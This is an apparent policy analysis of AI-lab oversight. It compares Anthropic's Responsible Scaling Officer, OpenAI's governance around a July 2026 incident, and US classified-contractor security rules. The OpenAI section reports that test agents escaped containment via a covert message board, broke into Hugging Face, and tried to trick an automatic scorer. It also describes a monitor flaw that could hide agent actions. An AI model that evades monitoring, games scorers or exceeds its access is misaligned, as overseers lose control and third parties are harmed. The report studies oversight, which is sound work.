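Under version 2.2, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer could decide what "insider" meant, because the role included making "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". Where the policy was unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic would follow the judgement of the officer or the chief executive and aim to clarify the wording in its next update. Neither employee mentioned a ruling by the officer or the chief executive. The second employee offered to argue for clearer wording in the next version.

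Anthropic had made a similar promise in October 2024, when it admitted several small failures to follow the first version of the policy, including finishing a set of evaluations three days late. One case involved an ambiguous rule, and Anthropic said it would clarify ambiguities proactively in future.

The next version, in February 2026, was a complete rewrite. The current version, 3.4 of July 2026, has no list of attackers that Anthropic promises to resist and no footnote about insiders. It still uses the word "insiders" but doesn't define it. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, but it now considers fixed lists of controls too rigid for future models. Anthropic removed the disputed clause without ever having to say in the policy whether it covered cloud staff.

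In Version 3.4, Anthropic recommends that all AI developers protect their weights against the strongest plausible attackers once AI can largely automate research. Companies bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime would not have to treat each other as threats. Google develops rival models and also hosts Claude, so its place in Anthropic's threat model would depend on whether Google had joined such a regime. Anthropic does not commit to following the recommendations on its own.

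### The Responsible Scaling Officer today

The Responsible Scaling Officer is "a designated member of staff" responsible for implementing the policy. The officer approves decisions to develop or deploy models, oversees resources, handles reports of non-compliance and interprets the rules. The officer also reviews major contracts, including deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy, which gives the officer a formal reason to examine a cloud agreement before Anthropic signs it.

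Version 3.4 does not state who appoints the officer, who can remove them, who sets their pay or whom they report to. These are most of the things an overseer's independence depends on. The officer and the chief executive jointly make the final decision on each Risk Report and on any development or deployment plans that follow from it, but the policy has no rule for resolving disagreements between them.

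| Matter | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous wording | The officer or chief executive decides, and Anthropic aims to clarify it in the next update | The officer makes judgement calls; there is no promise to clarify |
| Staff reports of non-compliance | Staff may report anonymously to the officer | Staff can choose another recipient, including an executive who does not report to the officer |
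| Reports about the officer | Anthropic provides a way to escalate them to a director | At least one recipient must be a director |
| What the board hears | The officer promptly reports cases that pose material risk, and gives regular updates on substantial cases | Anthropic promptly reports substantiated cases that pose material risk, and gives quarterly updates on all reports |
| Models on a partner's machines | Anthropic must document how they meet the ASL-3 criteria | There is no equivalent clause |
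| Inadequate safeguards | Anthropic restricts deployment and further scaling | Anthropic commits to delay only in certain competitive situations, such as when it has a clear lead |

The new version is better for staff who want to report a problem, because they no longer have to rely on the officer to receive the report, and the board hears about complaints that Anthropic rejected as well as those it upheld. But the channel is only for Anthropic's own staff. A technician at a Google data centre who noticed a problem would have to go through Google, and the officer might never hear of it.

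The officer also has less to enforce. Under version 2.2, the officer could ask for the document explaining how Claude met the ASL-3 criteria on Amazon's machines, and could treat its absence as a breach. Under version 3.4, the officer decides whether a cloud contract is consistent with a policy that contains little about clouds. Anthropic also commissions an outside review about once a year, but the review covers only whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, so a reviewer could confirm that the officer had examined a contract without considering whether the officer was right to approve it.

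The people who have held the post were also senior in the business. AI Productivity reported that in 2024 Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, took over from Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, who remained chief technology officer. The current policy does not name the officer. If Kaplan still holds the post, he is well placed to understand the models and get the chief executive's attention, but less so to judge research decisions, because he is one of the company's most senior scientists. As a founder, he also has a personal stake in its success.

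Anthropic's policy holds the outside experts who review its Risk Reports to a stricter test, which it does not apply to the officer. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the individuals doing the work may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and reviewers should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income.

### The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, sit above the officer. The officer and chief executive propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them. The Trust must be consulted about those changes but cannot veto them. Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs its approval for the choice of reviewer.

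The board and Trust must both approve the Risk Report if Anthropic wants to go ahead with a risky model largely on the grounds that other companies' models already pose similar risks. Otherwise, the officer and chief executive decide and then inform the board and Trust. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, describes the approval requirement as an additional commitment for special cases.

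The Trust's main power is over the board. On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US companies submit before selling shares to the public. As International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* describes the filing, the Trust can generally elect and remove the directors who will make up a majority of the board. Since boards can normally dismiss senior executives, the Trust probably has some indirect influence over who serves as Responsible Scaling Officer, though the policy gives it no part in the appointment.

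The seven founders will initially control a single share carrying 50.1 per cent of the vote on most matters that go to stockholders. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders can overrule the Trust if employees vote with them. If the officer is a founder, the Trust would be supervising a member of the group that can outvote it.

In the cloud dispute, the Trust could now ask for an outside review of a Risk Report's discussion of weight theft. The reviewer would see the report with almost nothing removed. Anthropic's contract with a cloud provider would determine whether the reviewer could see the provider's records.

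### Cloud providers as investors

Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic, so the officer may have to judge companies that partly own the officer's employer. Their shares give the cloud companies little direct power. International Business Times Australia reports that "strategic partners" hold most of Anthropic's Class N shares, which have no vote except where the law requires one. It does not name the partners, but the description fits the cloud companies. Class N shares generally gain a vote only when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer.

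A cloud company could not use Class N shares to remove the officer or cut the officer's pay or budget, because the founders hold most of the votes and the Trust chooses most of the directors. The cloud company's investment may give it a reason to guard the weights, since a theft would reduce the value of its stake. This reason is weaker for Google, which could also gain from knowing how a rival's model works.

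The supply contracts are a more serious threat to the officer's independence. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026), an article on a Kenyan news site, puts the computing contracts named in the filing at roughly $637 billion. The suppliers include Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, which develops the rival Grok models. Anthropic expects to spend up to $114.5 billion with Google alone through 2033. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion.

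An officer who found that Google had failed to protect the weights would be faulting a supplier that Anthropic needs to train and sell its models. The chief executive, who shares the final decision, and an officer with a large shareholding would both have a strong reason to look for a more lenient reading of the rules. This pressure would exist even if Google owned no part of Anthropic. It is an inference from the contracts and the officer's duties, as neither the policy nor the press accounts of the filing describe a cloud provider influencing the officer.

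Anthropic has deliberately spread its computing across several providers. This should make it easier for the officer to keep a new model off one provider's machines until that provider answers a question, because Anthropic could run the model elsewhere in the meantime. But more companies also hold the weights, so the officer has to obtain evidence from each.

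## OpenAI's board committee and the July 2026 incident

The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a hacking test, as Anthropic's models were in the Irregular incidents, but OpenAI ran the test environment itself. It did not need a supplier to hand over logs or stop a machine, so outsourcing does not explain why OpenAI took so long to act.

### Who can delay or stop work

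The Safety Advisory Group is internal to OpenAI. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes it as a group of safety leaders from several functions who assess what new models can do and whether their safeguards are adequate. The group also oversees the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's voluntary policy on severe risks. Under the April 2025 version, the group makes recommendations that OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject, so it cannot delay a model if the executives disagree.

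The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and oversees the executives' decisions. When OpenAI announced the committee's present role in September 2024, it named Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair and said the committee could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. That power is useful before a product launch, but it did not apply to the model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

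Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, joined the committee in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices. Since he was willing to say this publicly, he is probably also willing to challenge the chief executive in private. But a board committee meets only occasionally and can challenge only what it hears about.

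The CISO's place in the chain is harder to establish. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the CISO, the general counsel and the head of Safety Systems (the department that works on model safeguards) can each propose changes to a May 2026 document that explains how OpenAI meets Californian and European AI law. OpenAI's plan of action after the incident gave duties to security staff but did not mention the CISO, the CISO's manager or any power of the CISO to halt research. Security staff did have the practical means to halt work, since they took a compromised server offline on 5 July and shut down the tests two weeks later.

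### The warnings from May to July

The test was ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, some of which may be impossible. OpenAI ran it without the filters it applies to customers' use. It meant to keep the models off the internet. The models could reach one shared service, Artifactory, a store of software packages that OpenAI hosted itself. From May, agents (copies of a model working on separate tasks) used Artifactory to leave each other messages and to get onto the internet, first in training runs and later in the test. OpenAI gives the following dates for the warnings.

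| Date in 2026 | Signal | Who received it | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and agents on the internet without permission | An internal team that OpenAI does not name | OpenAI reports no action |
| 27 June | An alert about unusual scanning inside the research network | Responders, who traced it to the test and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
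| 5 July | An alert after heavy agent activity had crashed Artifactory | Incident responders, who found that someone had gained administrator control | They took the server offline and rebuilt it; hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face's public disclosure of a break-in | OpenAI, which was a Hugging Face customer | The next day it asked whether the break-in had affected its own data |
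| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity involving Artifactory credentials | OpenAI's security staff | They began stopping the test, and linked the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July |

By the end of June, at least two groups of OpenAI staff had seen the message board. Yet according to OpenAI, its existence and significance were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" when Artifactory failed a week later. The leaders therefore treated the incident as a server hack. They revoked credentials, blocked the known weak points and reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory. OpenAI does not explain why neither group's knowledge of the message board reached those leaders.

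The repair lasted about a day after testing resumed. By 8 July the agents had found another way onto the internet and set up a new message board, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI would very probably have prevented the attack if it had kept the tests off until someone had explained what the agents were doing. OpenAI does not say who approved the restart or whether that person knew about the 27 June alert.

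### When the committee became involved

The earliest dated mention of the Safety and Security Committee is in the public disclosure of 21 July, where OpenAI (2026) wrote that it was regularly briefing the committee on new infrastructure controls. Three days later, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the committee was overseeing the company's review. On 28 July, OpenAI promised to go over the results with the committee and the Safety Advisory Group when the review was complete.

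The committee's first known involvement therefore came about eight weeks after the internal team's observation in late May. OpenAI's accounts do not connect either body with any of the warnings before 19 July. This may have been consistent with the rules. OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* describes an AI Safety Incident Response Plan under which staff first decide whether an event counts as an incident, then rate its severity and notify the appropriate teams. If the on-call staff judged on 27 June that nothing serious was happening, they may have had no reason to tell anyone further up. In that case, the board's oversight depended on a judgement that the most junior people in the chain made under time pressure, probably without knowing what another team had seen in May.

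### What OpenAI paused

OpenAI moved quickly after 19 July. On 20 July it blocked all runs of ExploitGym and removed Artifactory from the research environment. OpenAI reports that by 23 July it had shut down all work involving the family of prototypes. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main prototype and the models derived from it. But on 29 July staff shut down another version from the same family that they had missed. An overseer with full power to stop a model also needs a reliable list of where it is running.

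The next pauses affected Astra, OpenAI's forthcoming flagship model, which had no part in the attack. In early August OpenAI halted any work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (a stage of training that rewards a model for success) for models it meant to deploy. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* adds that OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold. That run was still on hold on 26 August, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

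These decisions were expensive, and the executives who announced them presented them as firm. Amelia Glaese, the vice-president of research and safety, told reporters that teams could not proceed until their training runs met the requirements, however long that took, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. In its accounts of 26 August, OpenAI does not say whether the Safety and Security Committee ordered the pauses, approved them or heard about them afterwards. The pauses show that OpenAI's management can stop its own research, but not whether the committee could have forced it to.

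### What METR and Redwood Research examined

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI systems, to assess how the models had behaved. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited the assessment to events between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI gave the reviewers data, including about 1,300 transcripts with the models' written reasoning, and arranged conversations with staff. The reviewers published a 91-page report on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own.

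With this access, METR and Redwood identified about 1,200 agents that had used the message board and about 700 that had joined the attack. They also found that the agents could already produce the test answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting their answers. This corrects the usual explanation, which OpenAI gave in July, that the models broke into Hugging Face to obtain test solutions. In August, OpenAI agreed that many agents already had the answers.

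The review covered a period that began on the day the tests resumed and ended before OpenAI noticed anything. It left out the May observation, the on-call advice of 27 June, the investigation of 5 July, the response after 19 July, and the part played by the Safety Advisory Group and the committee. The review is therefore good evidence about the models but very limited evidence about the people supervising them. Outsiders have to rely on OpenAI for information about that supervision, and the company is still reviewing its own procedures. OpenAI also hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check key findings, but to assist the company's outside lawyers rather than to report to the public or the board.

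METR and Redwood did not depend on OpenAI for their jobs and could publish criticism, but they arrived after the attack and had no authority to declare a breach or stop a test. An internal overseer with standing access could have compared the May observation with the June alert while the tests were still running, but would also have had a salary and a manager at OpenAI, and perhaps shares in the company.

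METR and Redwood had closer access in a separate pilot from 21 July to 11 August, when each sent a researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could read internal code and documents, but only on OpenAI's premises, using its devices and with an escort. They found a flaw that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public version was a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact, and the researchers could not independently disclose what it had removed. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers have not verified this.

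### The assessors who arrived in November

On 16 November OpenAI announced a longer programme, described in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with four outside organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms, under which OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

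Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September that assessors would have employee-like access. Critics think the programme falls well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' remits are very narrow and that none of them can read the company's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), which carries the NPR report, adds that Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI responds that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

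The objection about Slack is strong, given what happened in May. A team that notices an agent behaving oddly may well mention it in a chat channel long before anyone writes a formal report. An assessor who sees only the records OpenAI has selected would probably miss that message. thezvi welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but agrees that it does not meet Altman's promise. OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord, a voluntary industry agreement that may require less than Altman promised.

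### New rules for stopping a run

OpenAI now runs automatic monitors that read models' reasoning and actions and page researchers and security engineers when something looks dangerous. According to OpenAI's post of 26 August, responders to the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is the most useful change, because staff in these cases are now expected to pause when they are unsure. On 27 June the test continued because on-call staff saw no need to stop it. The new rule would have helped then only if the monitors had rated that alert as severe.

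OpenAI claims that its current monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible, but the test behind it favours OpenAI, because the company ran the monitors on past transcripts after improving them with hindsight. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of monitoring at about 20 per cent, which gives research managers a reason to want less of it.

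OpenAI also promised to define which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. In August it had not said who would hold these powers. On 18 November it set out safeguards for research, internal use and outside release. Training takes place offline, and the system stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. Staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. A fast halt limits the damage once someone has decided to stop, but in June and July the delay came before that decision.

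### Changes in reporting lines and the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI reorganised its safety staff in July, before it disclosed the attack. Johannes Heidecke, a senior safety leader, left, and Saachi Jain took over temporarily. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*, a Turkish newspaper report, says the safety department now answers to Glaese, whose job covers research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said this would give safety engineers an earlier say in how OpenAI designs and launches models.

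Chen's argument is reasonable, because safety staff who see a model only just before launch have little time to change it. The arrangement also makes one executive responsible for both research progress and the people who may need to interrupt it. Glaese's firm position in August suggests she was willing to accept delays, though she took it a month after a public disaster. The same decision would have been much harder in June, when only a few people knew about the message board.

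OpenAI also has a head of preparedness, who leads work under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI advertised the job in December 2025, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the person hired would work within Safety Systems and help determine when a model needed more safeguards or restrictions. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team in July. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI preparedness team* that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Both accounts could be partly true if the staff moved to different managers and kept their duties.

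OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, but does not appear to have published the new version by late November. On 1 September it used the existing version to place Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest level it has assigned to any model, according to *Path to Astra*. A Critical rating triggers safeguards during development even if OpenAI has no plans to release the model. At the High level, one step below, the published commitment is to withhold deployment until OpenAI has sufficiently reduced the risks. A rewrite could close this gap by setting containment rules for research models that are dangerous but not yet Critical. It could also let the Safety Advisory Group impose a temporary stop while executives consider its advice.

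### Whether the failure lay in structure or execution

OpenAI mostly describes the incident as a failure of execution. It blames weaknesses in how it responded to and escalated early warnings, along with missing monitors and flaws in the models' training. OpenAI wrote in its 26 August post that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in the technical report it published the same day, it wrote only that they "could have". "Should" comes closer to admitting that somebody had a duty to act.

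Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI on 16 November and called the attack the predictable result of a company culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he alleges OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that he also alleges OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them without proper oversight. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

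Bonta's best evidence of a wider problem is that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. One bad decision by an on-call team cannot account for that many cases. But these are the company's own reports of lost control, not confirmed attacks, and it is unclear from the total how many were serious. No court has yet ruled on any of the claims.

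The on-call decision of 27 June was a failure of execution because the responders had traced the activity to the test but let it continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* similarly concludes that, over the whole period, OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

Other parts of the record suggest structural problems. OpenAI had separate response plans for AI safety incidents and cybersecurity incidents, and it concedes that agents' behaviour does not always fit either category. Its May 2026 risk assessments covered models it had deployed externally, but only some of those it used internally. It is still working out who may stop a run and who may approve a restart. With clearer rules, the on-call staff might still have made the same mistake, but someone else would have been responsible for checking it.

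Bonta wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's business practices, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He has sued both the company and the OpenAI Foundation. The Safety and Security Committee is part of the Foundation's board, so the case may produce evidence of what the committee's members knew before 21 July.

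## Security officers at companies that hold classified contracts

OpenAI left it unclear who could stop a research run. By contrast, American companies that work with government secrets must name the people responsible for security before they see any classified information, and a government agency inspects their security arrangements.

The rule, 32 CFR Part 117, covers any company, university or other outside body that the government trusts with classified information. Its current text is in eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), part of the government's online edition of its regulations. Five agencies share the supervision, but the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Department of Defense, covers an estimated 90 to 95 per cent of US classified contracts, according to GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026), an audit by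 the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress.

To hold a classified contract, a company needs a facility clearance, the government's decision that it is eligible for classified information up to a certain level. It cannot apply for one itself and must be sponsored by a government agency or a company that already has a clearance. Subcontractors that will see classified information need their own clearances, and the main contractor must hold one at least as high, even if only the subcontractors will see the information. Under Part 117 the government therefore deals directly with every company in the chain, while Tarn, the invented developer, has only a flow-down, a contract term that its contractors must pass on to their subcontractors.

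### The four posts

eCFR's *Procedures*, the section of the rule on how companies must organise their security, requires up to four named officials. All must be US citizens, except in unusual cases.

| Post | Main duty | Who may hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Senior management official | Has ultimate authority over the site's operations and remains accountable for them | A cleared employee |
| Facility security officer | Supervises and directs the security measures that the rule requires | A cleared employee, whom the senior management official appoints in writing |
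| Insider threat official | Runs a programme to detect people who may misuse their access | A cleared employee, appointed in the same way, who may also be the security officer |
| Information system security manager | Oversees the security of classified computer systems, if the company has any on site | An employee with suitable technical skills and clearance for everything on the systems |

The senior management official can give daily work to others but cannot delegate accountability for the site to a subordinate. The security officer and insider threat official must always hold full clearances. A new senior management official can start while the government decides on their clearance if a cleared employee covers the security duties and the board records the arrangement.

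Consultants may carry out security work if they take the same specialised training as employees who do it, but the four security posts are for employees. There is some room for argument because one clause treats a consultant as an employee "for security administration purposes". However, the rule mentions consultants separately when it describes security staff and does not open any of the four posts to them. If Tarn held a clearance, it could pay a consultant to write its procedures and train its workers, but it would still need to employ its own security officer. This is stricter than the US nuclear rule on transporting radioactive material, which allows contractors to run the whole programme.

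The rule also defines "insider" in a way that would have helped in the dispute over Anthropic's cloud providers. The term covers any cleared contractor personnel with authorised access to government or contractor resources, including networks and equipment. A subcontractor's cleared technician counts as an insider, just as the main contractor's staff do.

### How much the security officer can decide

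Companies must send questions about what the rule means to the government agency that supervises them, and they need the agency's approval before departing from the rule. A waiver request has to explain why the requirement is impractical, propose other measures and state how long the waiver would last. A security officer therefore has less power to interpret the rules than Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, but so does everyone else in the company, and a manager who wants a lenient reading has to persuade DCSA.

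The security officer probably cannot halt a profitable project if the senior management official refuses. The officer directs security measures, but the senior management official has the authority to direct whatever action is needed to protect classified information. The officer can still report the security problem to the government.

### Reports that go to the government

Under eCFR's text, the duty to report falls on cleared employees as well as on the company. Employees normally tell the security officer, and the company then files the report, but the rule has no step at which management approves it. Two kinds of report matter most here:

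- The company must promptly write to the nearest FBI office about actual, probable or possible espionage or sabotage at any of its sites, and send DCSA a copy.
- When someone reports a security violation involving classified information, the company must begin an inquiry immediately. If the inquiry confirms a loss or suspected compromise, the company must promptly tell DCSA. Its final report has to name the people mainly responsible and describe any disciplinary action.

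Staff who do not trust their managers can use government hotlines, which exist so that people can report problems without fear of reprisal. The government encourages staff to report to the company first but doesn't require it.

A main contractor must also report anything suggesting that a subcontractor cannot protect classified information, and a subcontractor must report the same about the main contractor. The subcontractor's duty is unusual because it has a commercial reason to keep quiet about a customer. The rule does little to protect the subcontractor, which must also notify the main contractor when it makes such a report.

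If AI developers and their testing firms had similar duties, a firm such as Irregular would have had to report a suspected failure at one client to an agency that also supervised its other clients.

### What DCSA inspects and what it can withdraw

DCSA's industrial security representatives carry out the reviews. Computer security specialists join them when a company has classified systems. DCSA also authorises those systems, much as an authorizing official does for government systems.

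Reviewers usually give notice but may arrive unannounced. They can examine staff and any area the company controls, and the company must arrange private interviews with employees and hand over relevant records when asked. A company that refuses to take part cannot keep its clearance. Department of Defense guidance sets a baseline of a review every 12 months for sites that hold classified material or have agreements about foreign ownership, and every 18 months for the rest, though DCSA may adjust these intervals based on risk. At the end of a review, DCSA rates the company and sets a timetable for fixing any problems.

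Between visits, the company inspects itself at least once a year. The senior management official must certify in writing that the inspection took place, that the other key managers know the results and that the company has taken suitable corrective action. This makes it harder for the official to claim later that they didn't know the results.

DCSA has several sanctions:

1. The government can suspend or revoke an individual's clearance, and the company must then immediately cut off that person's access.
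2. DCSA can invalidate the facility clearance. The company cannot win new classified contracts while it corrects the fault, but may continue existing ones if the agency that awarded them agrees.
3. DCSA can revoke the clearance if the company cannot or will not protect classified information. The company must then return the material or dispose of it as instructed.

Invalidation is the most useful of these against a company the government depends on, because DCSA can threaten the company's future income while the current work goes on. A government department may be as reluctant to lose the only maker of a radar as Tarn would be to leave its cloud provider. But the department therefore has an interest in letting the current work continue, even if the fault is serious.

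### Foreign owners

A foreign-owned company can hold classified contracts if the government is satisfied that the owner cannot use its position to gain access to the secrets or damage the work. To assess what it calls foreign ownership, control or influence, the government looks at whether a foreign interest has the power to direct a company's management or operations in a harmful way. That power can come from shares, a contract or influence over who joins the board.

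A foreign supplier can be a problem even if it owns no shares in the company. In that case, DCSA may accept changes to the contract, a reduction in foreign income or a physical separation between the classified work and the rest of the company. When the foreign interest owns shares, the usual measures depend on how much control the shares give it.

| Foreign interest's position | Possible measure | What it does |
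|---|---|---|
| Too few votes to elect a director, and no right to a board seat | Board resolution | The board certifies that the shareholder can be kept away from classified information, and confirms this every year |
| A right to a board seat but no effective control | Security control agreement | At least one cleared outside director joins the board |
| Effective ownership or control | Special security agreement | The owner keeps a voice in the business and some board seats, but not a majority |
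| Effective ownership or control, with the owner kept further away | Proxy agreement or voting trust | Cleared US citizens, approved by the government, vote the owner's shares and sit on the board |

The choice affects what work the company can do. Under a special security agreement, the company generally needs a separate government finding that its access to the most sensitive categories of information, such as top secret, is in the national interest. A proxy agreement or voting trust does not require this finding, but the owner gives up nearly all control. The proxy holders run the company without the owner's approval, though the agreement may reserve a few large decisions for the owner, such as a merger or the sale of most of the assets.

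### When the owner is also a supplier

Suppose Tarn holds a classified contract, and the foreign cloud company that hosts its systems offers to buy it. Under a special security agreement, events would go roughly as follows:

1. Tarn tells DCSA when the talks begin and submits a plan for limiting the buyer's influence.
2. Outside directors join Tarn's board. They must be cleared US citizens who live in the United States and have had no previous involvement with Tarn, the buyer or their affiliates.
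3. The outside directors and any cleared directors who are also Tarn executives form a permanent government security committee. The buyer's representatives have no seat on it unless DCSA makes an exception.
4. Tarn's management still selects the security officer, but the committee's chair must agree to the appointment and to any replacement. The officer works under the committee's authority and is its principal adviser.
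5. Tarn writes plans for the services it will continue to get from the buyer, and DCSA has to approve them before it treats the arrangement as final.
6. DCSA meets the committee at least once a year. The chair also sends DCSA an annual report that must describe every breach, including accidental ones.

Four kinds of plan are relevant. An affiliated operations plan sets out how Tarn will control the services that pass between it and the buyer, including those that go through another company. Tarn's would cover the hosting itself. An electronic communications plan shows which networks the companies share and which the buyer cannot enter, and covers matters such as remote administration, maintenance and separate email servers. A technology control plan limits what foreign staff and visitors can reach, for example with special badges and escorts. A facilities location plan helps DCSA decide whether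 the companies' offices are too close together, since they generally cannot share an address.

Outside directors must ensure that these plans work in practice. DCSA's guidance page *FOCI Roles and Responsibilities* requires both the committee and DCSA to give advance approval in dealings with affiliates. It also makes the directors responsible for ensuring that DCSA hears of any known attempt to violate the agreement.

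Together these measures block most of the ways the buyer could direct Tarn's security officer. The buyer cannot outvote the other directors or give the officer orders through the committee. If it persuades Tarn's management to replace the officer, the chair can refuse, and the annual report must give DCSA the reasons for any change in key managers. The buyer also can't secretly use its hosting work to watch the officer's investigation if the communications plan keeps it out of those systems.

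A threat to withdraw the hosting is harder to deal with. Under a proxy agreement or voting trust, Tarn would have to be able to operate as a viable business independently of the buyer, so DCSA could ask what would happen if the hosting stopped. The rule does not set this condition for a special security agreement. It also does not give the committee's chair a say over the officer's salary or bonus, so managers who want to please the owner could still use pay to pressure the officer.

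Outside directors seem to be fairly secure in their posts. *Navigating Foreign Ownership Mitigation in the Commercial Space Era* (Brower and Capito, 2025), written by lawyers who advise companies on these agreements, warns that it is difficult to remove "problematic" outside directors, who may complain to the government about improper control. That may be a burden for a company that has a poor director, but it also lets a good one disagree with the owner without expecting to be quickly removed.

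The paperwork is also a burden. Minutes from the Information Security Oversight Office (2026), which oversees the policy behind the programme, record an industry representative's complaint about the form on which companies declare foreign interests. She said a question about agreements with foreign persons was so broad that companies spent months gathering details of irrelevant commercial deals. An AI developer with suppliers in many countries would probably have the same difficulty.

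These measures apply only to foreign interests. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are American, so Anthropic's dependence on them would not require a security committee or a services plan even if all its contracts were classified. In the later case of TikTok's US business, by contrast, the cloud host also has a security role.

### How often the inspections happen

DCSA oversees more than 12,500 cleared sites and fell far short of reviewing them all on schedule in the years GAO examined. It completed 49 reviews in the 2021 fiscal year and 2,775 in 2022, when the pandemic restricted visits, then 3,618 in 2023, 4,692 in 2024 and 4,634 in 2025. In 2023 it completed about a third of the reviews it was supposed to do. GAO's public summary of April 2026 puts the figure at less than 40 per cent.

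Sites appear to become less secure when their reviews are late. DCSA officials said that for every year a review was late, they found 1.5 to 2.5 times as many vulnerabilities, weaknesses that someone could exploit to reach classified information. DCSA had an interest in showing that it needed more staff, so this estimate deserves some caution. But DCSA tries to visit the riskiest sites first, so sites with late reviews should be safer than average, and it still found more vulnerabilities at them.

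The shortage is partly due to a lack of money. In 2025 DCSA had 479 people working on industrial security and spent $163 million on it. In 2023 it asked the Under Secretary of Defense for Intelligence and Security, who oversees it, for a large expansion, including 230 more industrial security representatives. By September 2025 the Under Secretary's office had adopted none of the proposed options and said the request lacked supporting data. It was considering making reviews less frequent or giving some of the work to the armed services. DCSA doesn't depend on the companies it inspects for its budget, but that independence has limited value if it can't afford to visit their sites.

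DCSA has also turned to contractors. One of its centres oversees about 5,000 lower-risk sites that keep no classified material on the premises, roughly 40 per cent of the programme. In June 2025 the centre had 11 government employees and 47 contractors. All 12 focus groups that GAO held with DCSA's regional staff criticised the centre, mostly for having too few people and responding slowly to companies. DCSA is testing whether contractors could take over more of the review work.

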